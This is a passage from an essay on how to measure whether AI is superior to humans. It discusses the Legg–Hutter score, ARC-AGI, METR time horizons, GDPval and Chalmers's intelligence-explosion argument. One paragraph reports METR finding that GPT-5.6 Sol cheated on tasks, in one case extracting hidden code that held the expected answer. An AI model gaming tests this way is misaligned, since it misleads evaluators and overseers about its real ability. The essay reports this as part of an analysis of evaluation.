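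Dominance doesn't help either, because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. An AI therefore can't secure a higher score than people on every machine by dominating them everywhere. If one agent gets more reward than another in some environment, the two must act differently in some situation. A computable environment can reproduce that situation, then reward the second agent forever for its choice and give the first nothing. This is true however far ahead the first agent is in the environments that anybody will ever meet.

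### Whether some machines are more reasonable

These proofs rely on peculiar machines, and nobody would seriously propose using one built to make AIXI score badly. The theorems show that some choice of machine can produce almost any result, but not that sensible choices produce conflicting results. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, which do well in a wide range of environments. They also suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine itself.

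But it is hard to say exactly which machines are sensible. One could require short translators to and from some standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard. This rule might not exclude the dogmatic machine either. If AIXI sticks to its routine whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs a translator of at most about ten bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction has to include the routine, but it can still be short if the routine is a simple one such as "do nothing".

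The physicist Markus Müller tried to define the most natural machines as those visited most often in a long random walk from machine to machine. A shorter translator between two machines makes a move between them more likely. Müller found that the proportions of visits never stabilize, so this method doesn't single out any machines.

Another response is to look for a standard of success that doesn't depend on the machine. Leike and Hutter mention an agent called BayesExp, which explores more than AIXI does and whose average performance eventually approaches the best still possible for it in every computable environment. This is a weak standard. An agent can meet it by falling into a trap where nothing it does matters, since no agent could do better from there. BayesExp also has to try actions that it predicts will probably be disastrous, and most people would hesitate to call that superior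 intelligence.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat the choice of machine as a possible advantage. An average over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to usefulness in the actual one, and a different machine could shift the weight towards environments like ours. In practice, they suggest gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. This seems sensible, but somebody has to decide which sources are interesting, and the score was originally meant to avoid such decisions.

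The Legg–Hutter score has much the same limitation as weighted averages of human abilities. The comparison is clear if one agent scores higher with every machine that anyone could reasonably choose, and borderline if the ranking changes between reasonable choices. The score is simpler because it replaces a long list of weights with a single choice of machine, but that choice still requires human judgement.

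### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some critics have argued that general intelligence of this kind is impossible. Bruce Edmonds based his argument on David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method beats another on average when all possible problems count equally. If these theorems applied to the Legg–Hutter score, every agent would get the same score, and no AI could be superior to any human.

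Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their score doesn't use. Suppose an agent has seen 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to guess the next digit. If the shortest program for the sequence that keeps alternating takes 5 bits, and the shortest for the one that breaks the pattern takes 9, the first sequence has 16 times the weight of the second. An agent that expects the pattern to continue is then right in 16/17 of the cases by weight, or about 94 percent. Agents that notice patterns therefore score higher than agents that don't.

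This reply fully answers the theorems as they stand. Legg and Hutter concede that a more general theorem might limit the scores of agents that computers can run, although they knew of none. But the reply depends entirely on the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

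There are two ways to defend the preference for simplicity. One is that the actual world has turned out to be full of simple regularities, so agents that expect them tend to succeed. That is a good reason to weight environments by how much they resemble the actual world, which isn't quite the same as weighting them by simplicity. The other is that people consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations, as the number sequence suggests. This makes the score match the ordinary concept of intelligence better, but it also builds a human opinion about it into the formula.

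The preference for simplicity also means, oddly, that any particular complicated environment people care about counts for almost nothing. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of less than one part in 10³⁰, and describing the task of running a hospital would surely take far more than 100 bits. Complicated environments can matter collectively, because there are so many of them, but two AIs could differ enormously in how well they ran hospitals and still have practically identical scores.

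### From a formula to a test

Researchers in Spain and Australia tried to turn the idea into a test they could administer. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) complain that the tests in practical use either lack a mathematical foundation or can't be given to every kind of system, and that most have both faults.

An early attempt was the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s. It consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, except that each has a calculated complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j, completed by m, has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x, completed by g, has a complexity of 12. The calculation uses a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. Each question has one answer that is much simpler than the others, so the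 choice of reference machine matters less. But the C-test only covers continuing or completing patterns, and fairly simple programs can do well on such tests without being able to do much else.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an "anytime" test in which the examinee acts and receives rewards. The test should suit any creature or machine, at any level of ability and any speed. An examiner could stop it at any moment and get an estimate of the examinee's intelligence, with longer tests giving more accurate estimates. The test would also adjust its difficulty to the examinee.

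To make this practical, they had to restrict the environments. An environment that gives every agent the full reward adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help compare agents. If a single wrong move ends all reward, the test shows very little about what the agent could have learned afterwards. They therefore require that actions continue to affect the reward and that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. They also give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. Each change improves the test but is also a decision about what the test should reward.

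### People against a simple program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people from a university department, aged 20 to 50, and to a program that used Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard method in which a program estimates from experience how much reward each action will bring in each situation.

Each test had seven small worlds of three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around each world in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards, ranging from −1 to 1, in the cells they visited. Players could see the whole world but had to work out which character was which. The researchers used neutral symbols for the characters, since a skull for Evil would have given people an unfair hint. Players had 20 moves in the smallest world and 80 in the largest, with 350 moves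 across all seven.

| | Average reward | Standard deviation | Correlation between complexity and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 | −0.257 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 | −0.444 |

The program scored slightly higher than the people, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If the people and the program were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. Both did worse when the characters' patterns were more complex, which is some evidence that the complexity measure reflects difficulty.

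Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning, a simple learning program, very intelligent, so they concluded that the tests probably weren't general enough. Several features of the experiment had helped the program. Good and Evil repeated fixed sequences of moves and never reacted to the player. The researchers had also tried 400 combinations of settings for the program, each over 1,000 practice sessions, and used the best one. They thought more complex worlds and more moves might change the results, but they weren't sure people would benefit, because people already found some of the harder patterns very difficult.

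They were surely right to distrust the result. A good measure should give the ordinary answer in clear cases, and this was a clear case. But they used the ordinary concept of intelligence to judge the formal test. If the formula had replaced that concept, one would expect the reverse. It is also possible that the test was a fair sample and that people really are mediocre in abstract environments unconnected to human life, as Legg and Hutter had suspected. In that case, a high Legg–Hutter score wouldn't be quite what people mean by intelligence. An experiment with 20 people and 140 environments can't show which explanation is right.

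Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a method of learning, so the fair comparison is with the method used to train a language model. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same training data. People are somewhere in between, since everyone who took the test had already spent at least 20 years learning about other things.

### Environments as voters

*Intelligence via Ultrafilters* (2019), by the mathematician Samuel Alexander, proposes a way to compare agents without adding up their rewards. It treats agents as candidates in an election and environments as the voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin.

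Arrow's theorem rules out a satisfactory method of this kind when the number of voters is finite, but here the voters are environments, and there are infinitely many of them. Alexander's comparators use a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, which amounts to a list of the groups of environments that can decide an election. If a group is on the list, so is every larger group that contains it. If two groups are on the list, so is the group of environments they share. If all the environments are split into two groups, exactly one of the two is on the list.

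These rules prevent the cycles that majority voting can produce. Suppose A beats B in one winning group of environments and B beats C in another. A then beats C in every environment that belongs to both groups. Those environments also form a winning group, so A beats C overall. With infinitely many environments, the list of winning groups can meet all these conditions without letting any single environment decide every comparison.

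The theory avoids Arrow's theorem elegantly, but its rules imply that if no single environment can determine the ranking, no finite group of environments can either. An AI could therefore beat every human at every task that anyone will ever set without affecting the ranking. This makes the theory useless as a guide to testing, though it wasn't meant to be one.

It doesn't remove the need to choose either. Suppose an AI beats a person in infinitely many environments and the person beats the AI in infinitely many others. Some of the possible lists rank the AI higher and some rank the person higher, and the rules don't favour one list over another. Mathematicians can prove that suitable lists exist, but the proof doesn't show how to write one down. With the Legg–Hutter score, people can at least say which reference machine they are using.

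### Superintelligence on a continuum

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score more modestly. They define AGI and superintelligence informally, by comparison with an ordinary person and a large group of experts, and use the score to explain why they don't need sharper definitions. The score is continuous, with AIXI at the top. If superintelligence is far above AGI on this scale, exactly where each begins doesn't matter much, just as people can tell a mountain from a hill without agreeing on a minimum height for mountains.

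They say that their use of the score is "not literal". Nobody calculates it for any real system, and they accept that an AI may be far above people at some tasks and below them at others while its overall score rises smoothly. The continuum is meant to show that it makes sense to talk about more and more general intelligence, and that there is a theoretical limit for AI systems to approach. Some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, although the simplest need enormously more of it for each small gain.

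This is a good reply to the vagueness part of the objection, because minds far apart on the scale would be clear cases. It also gives a definite meaning to the idea that minds could be more intelligent than any human, provided people are not already close to the top. Hardly anyone believes they are, but nobody has measured the human score, and Legg and Hutter are uncertain about it.

The reply is much weaker against the complaint that the ranking depends on what one chooses to count. Each reference machine has its own continuum, and an AI could be above people on one and below them on another, whereas a mountain is higher than a hill in any unit of length. Genewein and colleagues could answer that a true superintelligence would be so far ahead that it would rank above people on every reasonable machine. That may well be correct, but the formula can't establish how future systems will perform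 or which machines are reasonable.

Their own definition of superintelligence requires an AI to surpass people at virtually all tasks of human interest, which leaves out nearly all the computable environments that the score covers. They acknowledge that restricting the tasks in this way with a hard boundary would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is the best possible agent. The strongest theorems therefore apply to a score that covers mostly tasks nobody cares about, and limiting the score to tasks people do care about would require someone to specify them.

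## Measures tied to human abilities and human work

Some researchers start from lists that people already use, such as the abilities in intelligence tests or the jobs that employers pay for, rather than specify tasks from scratch. They give up any claim to be neutral between humans and machines, but they get measures that testers can run. The leading AI systems of late 2026 do better than most people on some of these measures.

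### The abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To decide what that covers, they turned to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which combines Carroll's classification of human abilities with an older one and guides the design of many intelligence tests. They drew up a list of ten abilities and gave each 10 points out of 100. Their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, were:

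| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is now several generations old, so its total is a poor guide to current systems, but its scores show how the measure works. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, so the total depends on how they divided the abilities. Memory counts as three of the ten. If it counted as one, and the resulting eight abilities were weighted equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 65.

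A total score can also hide the complete absence of an important ability. An AI with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing long-term memories would score 90, which sounds almost human. It would be like a colleague who arrives every morning with no memory of anything since the job began. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case and compare it to amnesia. An AI that scored 9 out of 10 on every ability would also get 90, and most employers would much rather have that one. Multiplying the scores would give the forgetful AI zero, which seems too harsh for something so capable. Publishing the lowest score next to the total is simpler.

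It also isn't obvious what should count as memory. Developers can let a model search its old conversations or reread a very long record of them. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such methods as compensating for a missing ability. Chen uses "memory" as an example of a word that means different things for humans and machines, since one can add memory to a computer but not to a person. A definition that relies on such a word is less exact than it seems.

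A score of 100 would mean only that an AI had matched a well-educated adult. The ten points for mathematics cover arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, with two points each. GPT-5 already had all ten, so a later model couldn't score higher in mathematics even if it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. To measure superiority this way, researchers would have to remove the ceiling from each ability and check whether an AI was ahead on all of them, or go back to choosing weights.

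### Learning something new

Chollet objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a particular task with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a simplified form, the formula for one task is:

efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

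The full measure is a weighted average of this over a range of tasks. Suppose two programs start with knowledge worth 80 games of practice at a new card game, and one reaches a given standard after 20 practice games while the other needs 20,000. Their denominators are 80 + 20 = 100 and 80 + 20,000 = 20,080, so the first is about 200 times more efficient at that game. Chollet's exact version measures knowledge and experience by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate it, for much the same reason as the Legg–Hutter score.

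His ARC-AGI tests are a practical substitute. They use puzzles that require only very basic knowledge, such as counting or what an object is, so that nobody should have much of an advantage from prior learning. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what the aim is, and their score depends on how many actions they use.

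*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the human results for the grid puzzles, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores of AI systems up to November 20, 2026.

| Test | People | GPT-6.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two testers solved each puzzle | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | 100% | 97.7% |

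Between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and the organizers kept the puzzles that at least two of them had solved. This shows that people can solve each puzzle, but any one person would not necessarily score 100 percent.

AI systems improved quickly at ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent when the test came out. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, and in September GPT-6 scored 99.95 percent. Poor results on abstract puzzles were one reason people and AI systems didn't fit on a common scale, but that reason has largely disappeared for the leading models.

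On the ARC-AGI-3 test, "superior" has a clear meaning: learning a new game in fewer actions than people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level of each game was the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This is a stricter standard than the typical person's performance because it excludes everyone who failed. At its maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The percentage score shows almost none of this lead because it is capped at 100.

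Scores in this comparison can mislead because they depend on the setup as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra's best result was 99.9 percent in a setup that preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. People keep their memories between moves, so the first setup seems closer to the conditions they played under. ARC Prize, however, thinks a true AGI should also be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

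The action count also leaves out most of Chollet's denominator, because it includes the experience a system gains during a game but not what it learned before. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and the model would then seem to learn quickly because it had already practised. The human players also had decades of experience, so nobody knows the full denominator for either the humans or the AI systems.

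Some results suggest that preparation matters a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score 83.9 and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4 and 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Such a gap would be very surprising if both tests measured a single ability to learn new things. However, the formats are quite different, so the gap could also reflect a real difference in the ability to explore. ARC Prize doesn't consider GPT-6 Astra an AGI, partly because ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations people have to learn about.

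### The length of task an AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures AI ability in human working time. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon is an hour, the AI succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a software engineer an hour. The AI's own speed doesn't count, and it might need only five minutes for each task.

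*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* describes the calculation for the 228 tasks, mostly in software, that METR used until its latest report. Engineers usually made about four timed attempts at each task, and METR averaged the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead. Each AI then tried the tasks several times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

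log(chance of success / chance of failure) = α − β × log₂(task length)

The left side is zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the horizon is the length at which the two terms on the right cancel. If α is 3, β is 0.5 and lengths are in minutes, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same AI would complete about 80 percent of 9-minute tasks and 19 percent of eight-hour tasks. A single horizon is therefore a very incomplete measure of an AI's reliability.

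In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best models of March 2025 reached about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, whereas METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024.

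This scale has no mark for the human level, so it is hard to say what "superior" would mean on it. A task's length is based only on the times of people who completed it. An AI with a horizon of 27 hours fails at half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, but may finish the other half in a few hours. Comparing the AI with people requires their success rates on the same tasks, under a limit on time or money. Kinniment and colleagues also made such comparisons and found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people on coding and optimization tasks.

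Rapid progress also makes the measure hard to extend. At the current rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so 27 hours would become about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. If METR then had four engineers try each of 30 tasks of that length, they would need 32,400 hours, about 16 years of work for one person. A year later, the tasks would have to be ten times longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay from inside METR, therefore expresses doubt that METR's testers can create software tasks long enough for the latest agents.

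The older set of tasks had already become too easy. In January METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that took at least eight hours, but only from 14 to 31. METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When an AI completes nearly every task in a set, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures and on the shape of the fitted curve. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less.

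The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the older results and found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could become anything from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the evidence for rapid progress is much firmer than the estimate of any particular horizon.

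Equal multiples of a time horizon also do not represent equal gains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimates how hard each task is for AI systems and compares this with how long it takes people. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for an AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Very long tasks may also differ from METR's self-contained tasks, because most projects that take people months involve working with others.

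OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the measure can mislead. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted cheating attempts as successes or failures. Counting them as failures seems right for measuring honest work, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it properly.

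Horizons on tests may also be far longer than horizons on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. One projection, which converts scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons, gives 26.7 hours for tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The paper puts the figure at about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and about 9 minutes for Google's. Part of the gap probably comes from the conversion, and staff may give AI some tasks that nobody could complete as described. But only very large errors could explain a factor of more than a hundred, so horizons probably are shorter on ordinary work than on tidy tasks.

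### Experts comparing finished work

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests AI models on work that people are paid to do, in 44 occupations across nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and produced a finished piece of work for each. Another expert in the same occupation compares the professional's version with an AI's, without knowing which is which, and chooses the better one or calls it a tie.

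The usual score is the percentage of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. At the launch in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 that December and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. "Superior" would naturally mean that experts prefer the AI's work more often than not, but a score above 50 percent isn't enough to show this, because it includes ties. An AI with 30 wins, 30 ties and 40 losses scores 60 percent even though it lost more often than it won.

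Blind comparison can assess quality that no answer key could capture, and it prevents graders from marking work down just because a machine produced it. But experts often disagree about which version is better. In OpenAI's checks, two human graders gave the same verdict only about 71 percent of the time. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. An AI that wrote nine slightly better contracts and a tenth that bankrupted the client would still have a 90 percent win rate.

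The Remote Labor Index shows how much an AI's score depends on the choice of work. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, collected real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's, so the statistic is almost the same as GDPval's. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, the highest result until then. GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent, although the older GPT-5.4 had scored 83 percent on GDPval. Either of these results alone would give a badly mistaken idea of how close AI was to replacing professionals.

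The two tests cover different jobs, and freelance projects often require a large set of files that have to work together. GDPval also gives the AI a clear description of what to produce and the files it needs. Employees often have to find these things out for themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on their own organization's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held it to the standards they would apply to a person. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

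Even the choice of occupations is open to dispute. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think GDPval should not have selected fields by their share of the economy, because the most powerful models are too expensive for much ordinary work. Their test has 206 tasks in fields where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. That is reasonable for an investor who wants to follow the leading models, but an official who wants to know how many clerks might lose their jobs would need the omitted tasks.

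### One model, four answers

These measures can give very different results for the same model, as they do for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of November 2026. For two of the measures, the closest evidence is a result for public models generally or a condition that GPT-6.2 Astra would have to meet.

| Measure | Evidence | Is it superior to people? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten human abilities | It can score at most 90 if it stores no lasting memories | No, if so |
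| Learning new games | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, compared with the median successful player |
| Time horizon | Public models reach up to 27 hours | The scale has no human level |
| Paid work | Below Epoch AI's standard for an employee | No, at that organization |

More accurate tests wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because a model can quickly learn the rules of a small game and still fail to work out what a colleague wants from a chart.

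The measures can also rank the same two AI systems differently. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and sets a record of 170 for mathematics, but it trails by 164 to 167 on software engineering. METR's tasks, which are mostly software, would therefore tend to favour Claude, while a test with more mathematics would favour GPT-6 Astra.

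The business professor Ethan Mollick (2026), who used Claude Fable 5.2 for his own work, calls it "almost" an AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines an AGI as an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He thinks the model often works at an expert's level but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He finds that these gaps are no longer simple mistakes, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder to turn into test questions.

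### When the answer key is wrong

All four measures rely on people to supply a baseline, an answer or a judgment, so they work less well as AI systems become more capable than those people.

Answer keys can contain mistakes, as when some of SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected correct solutions, and these mistakes can put the weaker test-taker ahead. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on four of them. An AI that answers every question correctly scores 96. A physicist who gets 93 of the other questions right and makes the same four mistakes as the people who wrote the key scores 97. This is plausible because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. A few bad questions can decide the result when both scores are near the top of the scale, but they hardly matter at the human level, where both sides get many other questions wrong.

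Graders can correct an answer key when they notice that a strong model's answer differs from it. But they have to check the model's reasoning, which is more difficult for harder problems. If they check only the answers that differ from the key, they will also miss cases where the model and the key give the same wrong answer.

Tests also can't measure much improvement once scores are near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems. A much better mathematician could score only two points higher. Writing harder problems helps for a while, but somebody has to know the answers, and eventually even the best problem writers won't be able to solve them.

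### Showing superiority without a human grader

A direct contest can show which player is stronger without anyone knowing the right move. Humans stopped being serious opponents for chess programs long ago, but the programs can still play each other, and ratings put the results on one scale. In the standard rating system, a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91 percent, counting a draw as half a win. If one program is 400 points above the world champion and another is 400 points above that program, the second program should score about 99 percent against the champion, even if they never play. The scale can continue upwards as long as programs keep beating other programs.

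A high rating doesn't guarantee success against every opponent. In 2023 the amateur player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a Go program that was stronger than any human by normal standards, using a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses. The Go program was superior on average against ordinary opponents, but its rating didn't reflect a weakness that a person could exploit once someone had pointed it out.

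For other tasks, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Computer-checked proofs have the same advantage on a much larger scale. The software confirms every step, so nobody has to know the answer in advance or even follow the argument. People only have to check that the proof is of the statement they were interested in.

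An open problem also has its own human baseline, because every mathematician who tried to solve it had failed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore stronger evidence of superhuman ability than a perfect score on any exam. But a mathematician found it together with Claude, so the comparison is between a person with an AI and people without one. Genewein and colleagues mention a proposed proof, also in a form a computer can check, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Their other examples include AI agents that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. Testers can confirm such a flaw by running the attack and seeing whether it gives them control of the machine.

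Evidence of this kind comes from an unrepresentative selection of tasks. An AI's superiority is easiest to show on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers can also train AI most easily on those tasks. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, and cautioned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

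METR's November tests included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the idea that abilities improve more slowly when developers can't easily reward them.

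But tasks like these would also make superiority hard to recognize. If human experts set the correct scores for philosophical arguments, an AI with better judgment than the experts will lose marks whenever it disagrees with them. Readers can easily reject a useless evaluation, but they might also find a brilliant one strange. One remedy is to wait for results. For example, an AI and a team of scientists could each choose a research programme, receive the same budget for it, and be compared on what the programmes discover. The comparison would need many programmes on each side, because a single discovery can be luck. It could also take ten years, and the AI being tested would no longer be in use by then.

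## Claims about powerful AI that need no overall measure

If the objection is right and no fact makes one mind superior to another overall, then the prediction that AI will become more intelligent than people is neither true nor false. But many predictions about AI are more specific. They concern how fast it will improve, what it could discover or how much damage it could do, and they might still be true or false.

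### An intelligence explosion without intelligence

The prediction of an intelligence explosion seems especially vulnerable to the lack of an overall measure. In a 2009 talk in New York, Chalmers argued that machines more intelligent than people would design machines more intelligent still. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who attended, complained that Chalmers had neither defined intelligence nor explained how to measure it. Without a measure, nobody could tell a human-level machine from one far above that level. Chalmers answered that the argument needed only some quantity G, connected in some way to other mental capacities. Pigliucci thought this was far too vague to be an answer.

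In the paper published the next year, Chalmers spells it out. The argument now uses two capacities. G is a capacity that helps a system to build systems with more of the same capacity, and H is one that people care about, such as the ability to do science. It relies on these definitions:

- A system's building capacity, written G′, is the highest level of G in any system it could create.
- G strictly tracks H if a system with more G than another always has at least as large a proportional lead in H. A system with 10 percent more G must have at least 10 percent more H.
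- G loosely tracks H if a high enough level of G guarantees any level of H, however high.
- G is self-amplifying, starting from people, if people can create a system with more G than they have, and if G strictly tracks G′ in the systems that follow.

Chalmers's premises are that G is self-amplifying and loosely tracks H. He concludes that both will rise far above human levels unless something prevents systems from using their capacities.

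Programming ability could serve as G. Suppose human programmers have a level of 100 and the best programming system they could build has a level of 110. Because this system is 10 percent better than the programmers, strict tracking implies that the best system it could build is at least 10 percent better than the best the programmers could build, which means a level of at least 121. The same reasoning gives at least 133 for the next system, and so on without end. Reaching a hundred times the human level takes at most 49 generations.

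Scientific reasoning (H) can rise much more slowly. In this example, it starts at 50 and gains 20 points each time programming ability grows tenfold.

| Generation | Programming ability | Scientific reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 50 |
| 25th system | 1,080 | 71 |
| 49th system | 10,700 | 91 |
| 97th system | 1,035,000 | 130 |

Programming loosely, though not strictly, tracks science here because science eventually passes any given level. If science instead levelled off at 80, loose tracking would fail, because no amount of programming ability would take science past 80.

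Chalmers also shows that weaker premises are enough. The tracking has to hold only within one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond people. The process could even start with a system whose overall intelligence was far below the human level, provided it could improve itself. So nobody has to claim that either the first or the last system is superior to people in general.

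### Choosing the scale

Making claims about powerful AI without an overall measure answers the complaint that there is no such thing as overall intelligence, but it still requires measurement. Strict tracking compares percentages, so it requires a ratio scale, which most mental abilities lack.

Chalmers also notes that if the original argument succeeds with one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail with some rescaled version of that measure, such as a logarithmic one. The same is true of programming ability. On a logarithmic scale, the human programmers would score 2, the first system 2.041 and the second 2.083. Each generation adds about 0.041, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total, so strict tracking fails. A hundredfold increase in the score takes nearly 4,800 generations instead of 49, although the systems are the same.

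Chalmers's solution is to allow only measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive ones. That rules out absurd scales, but intuitions about whether one programmer is twice as good as another are not very firm. It seems safer to state the prediction as a list of feats. Whether a system can design a working vaccine in a day doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The prediction then is that successive systems will keep improving enough to reach those feats, and people can debate that without agreeing on units.

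The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be too human-centred to capture what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered in a later reply to critics that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter enormously. His answer seems right, and it applies equally well to a list of feats.

### Whether the returns diminish

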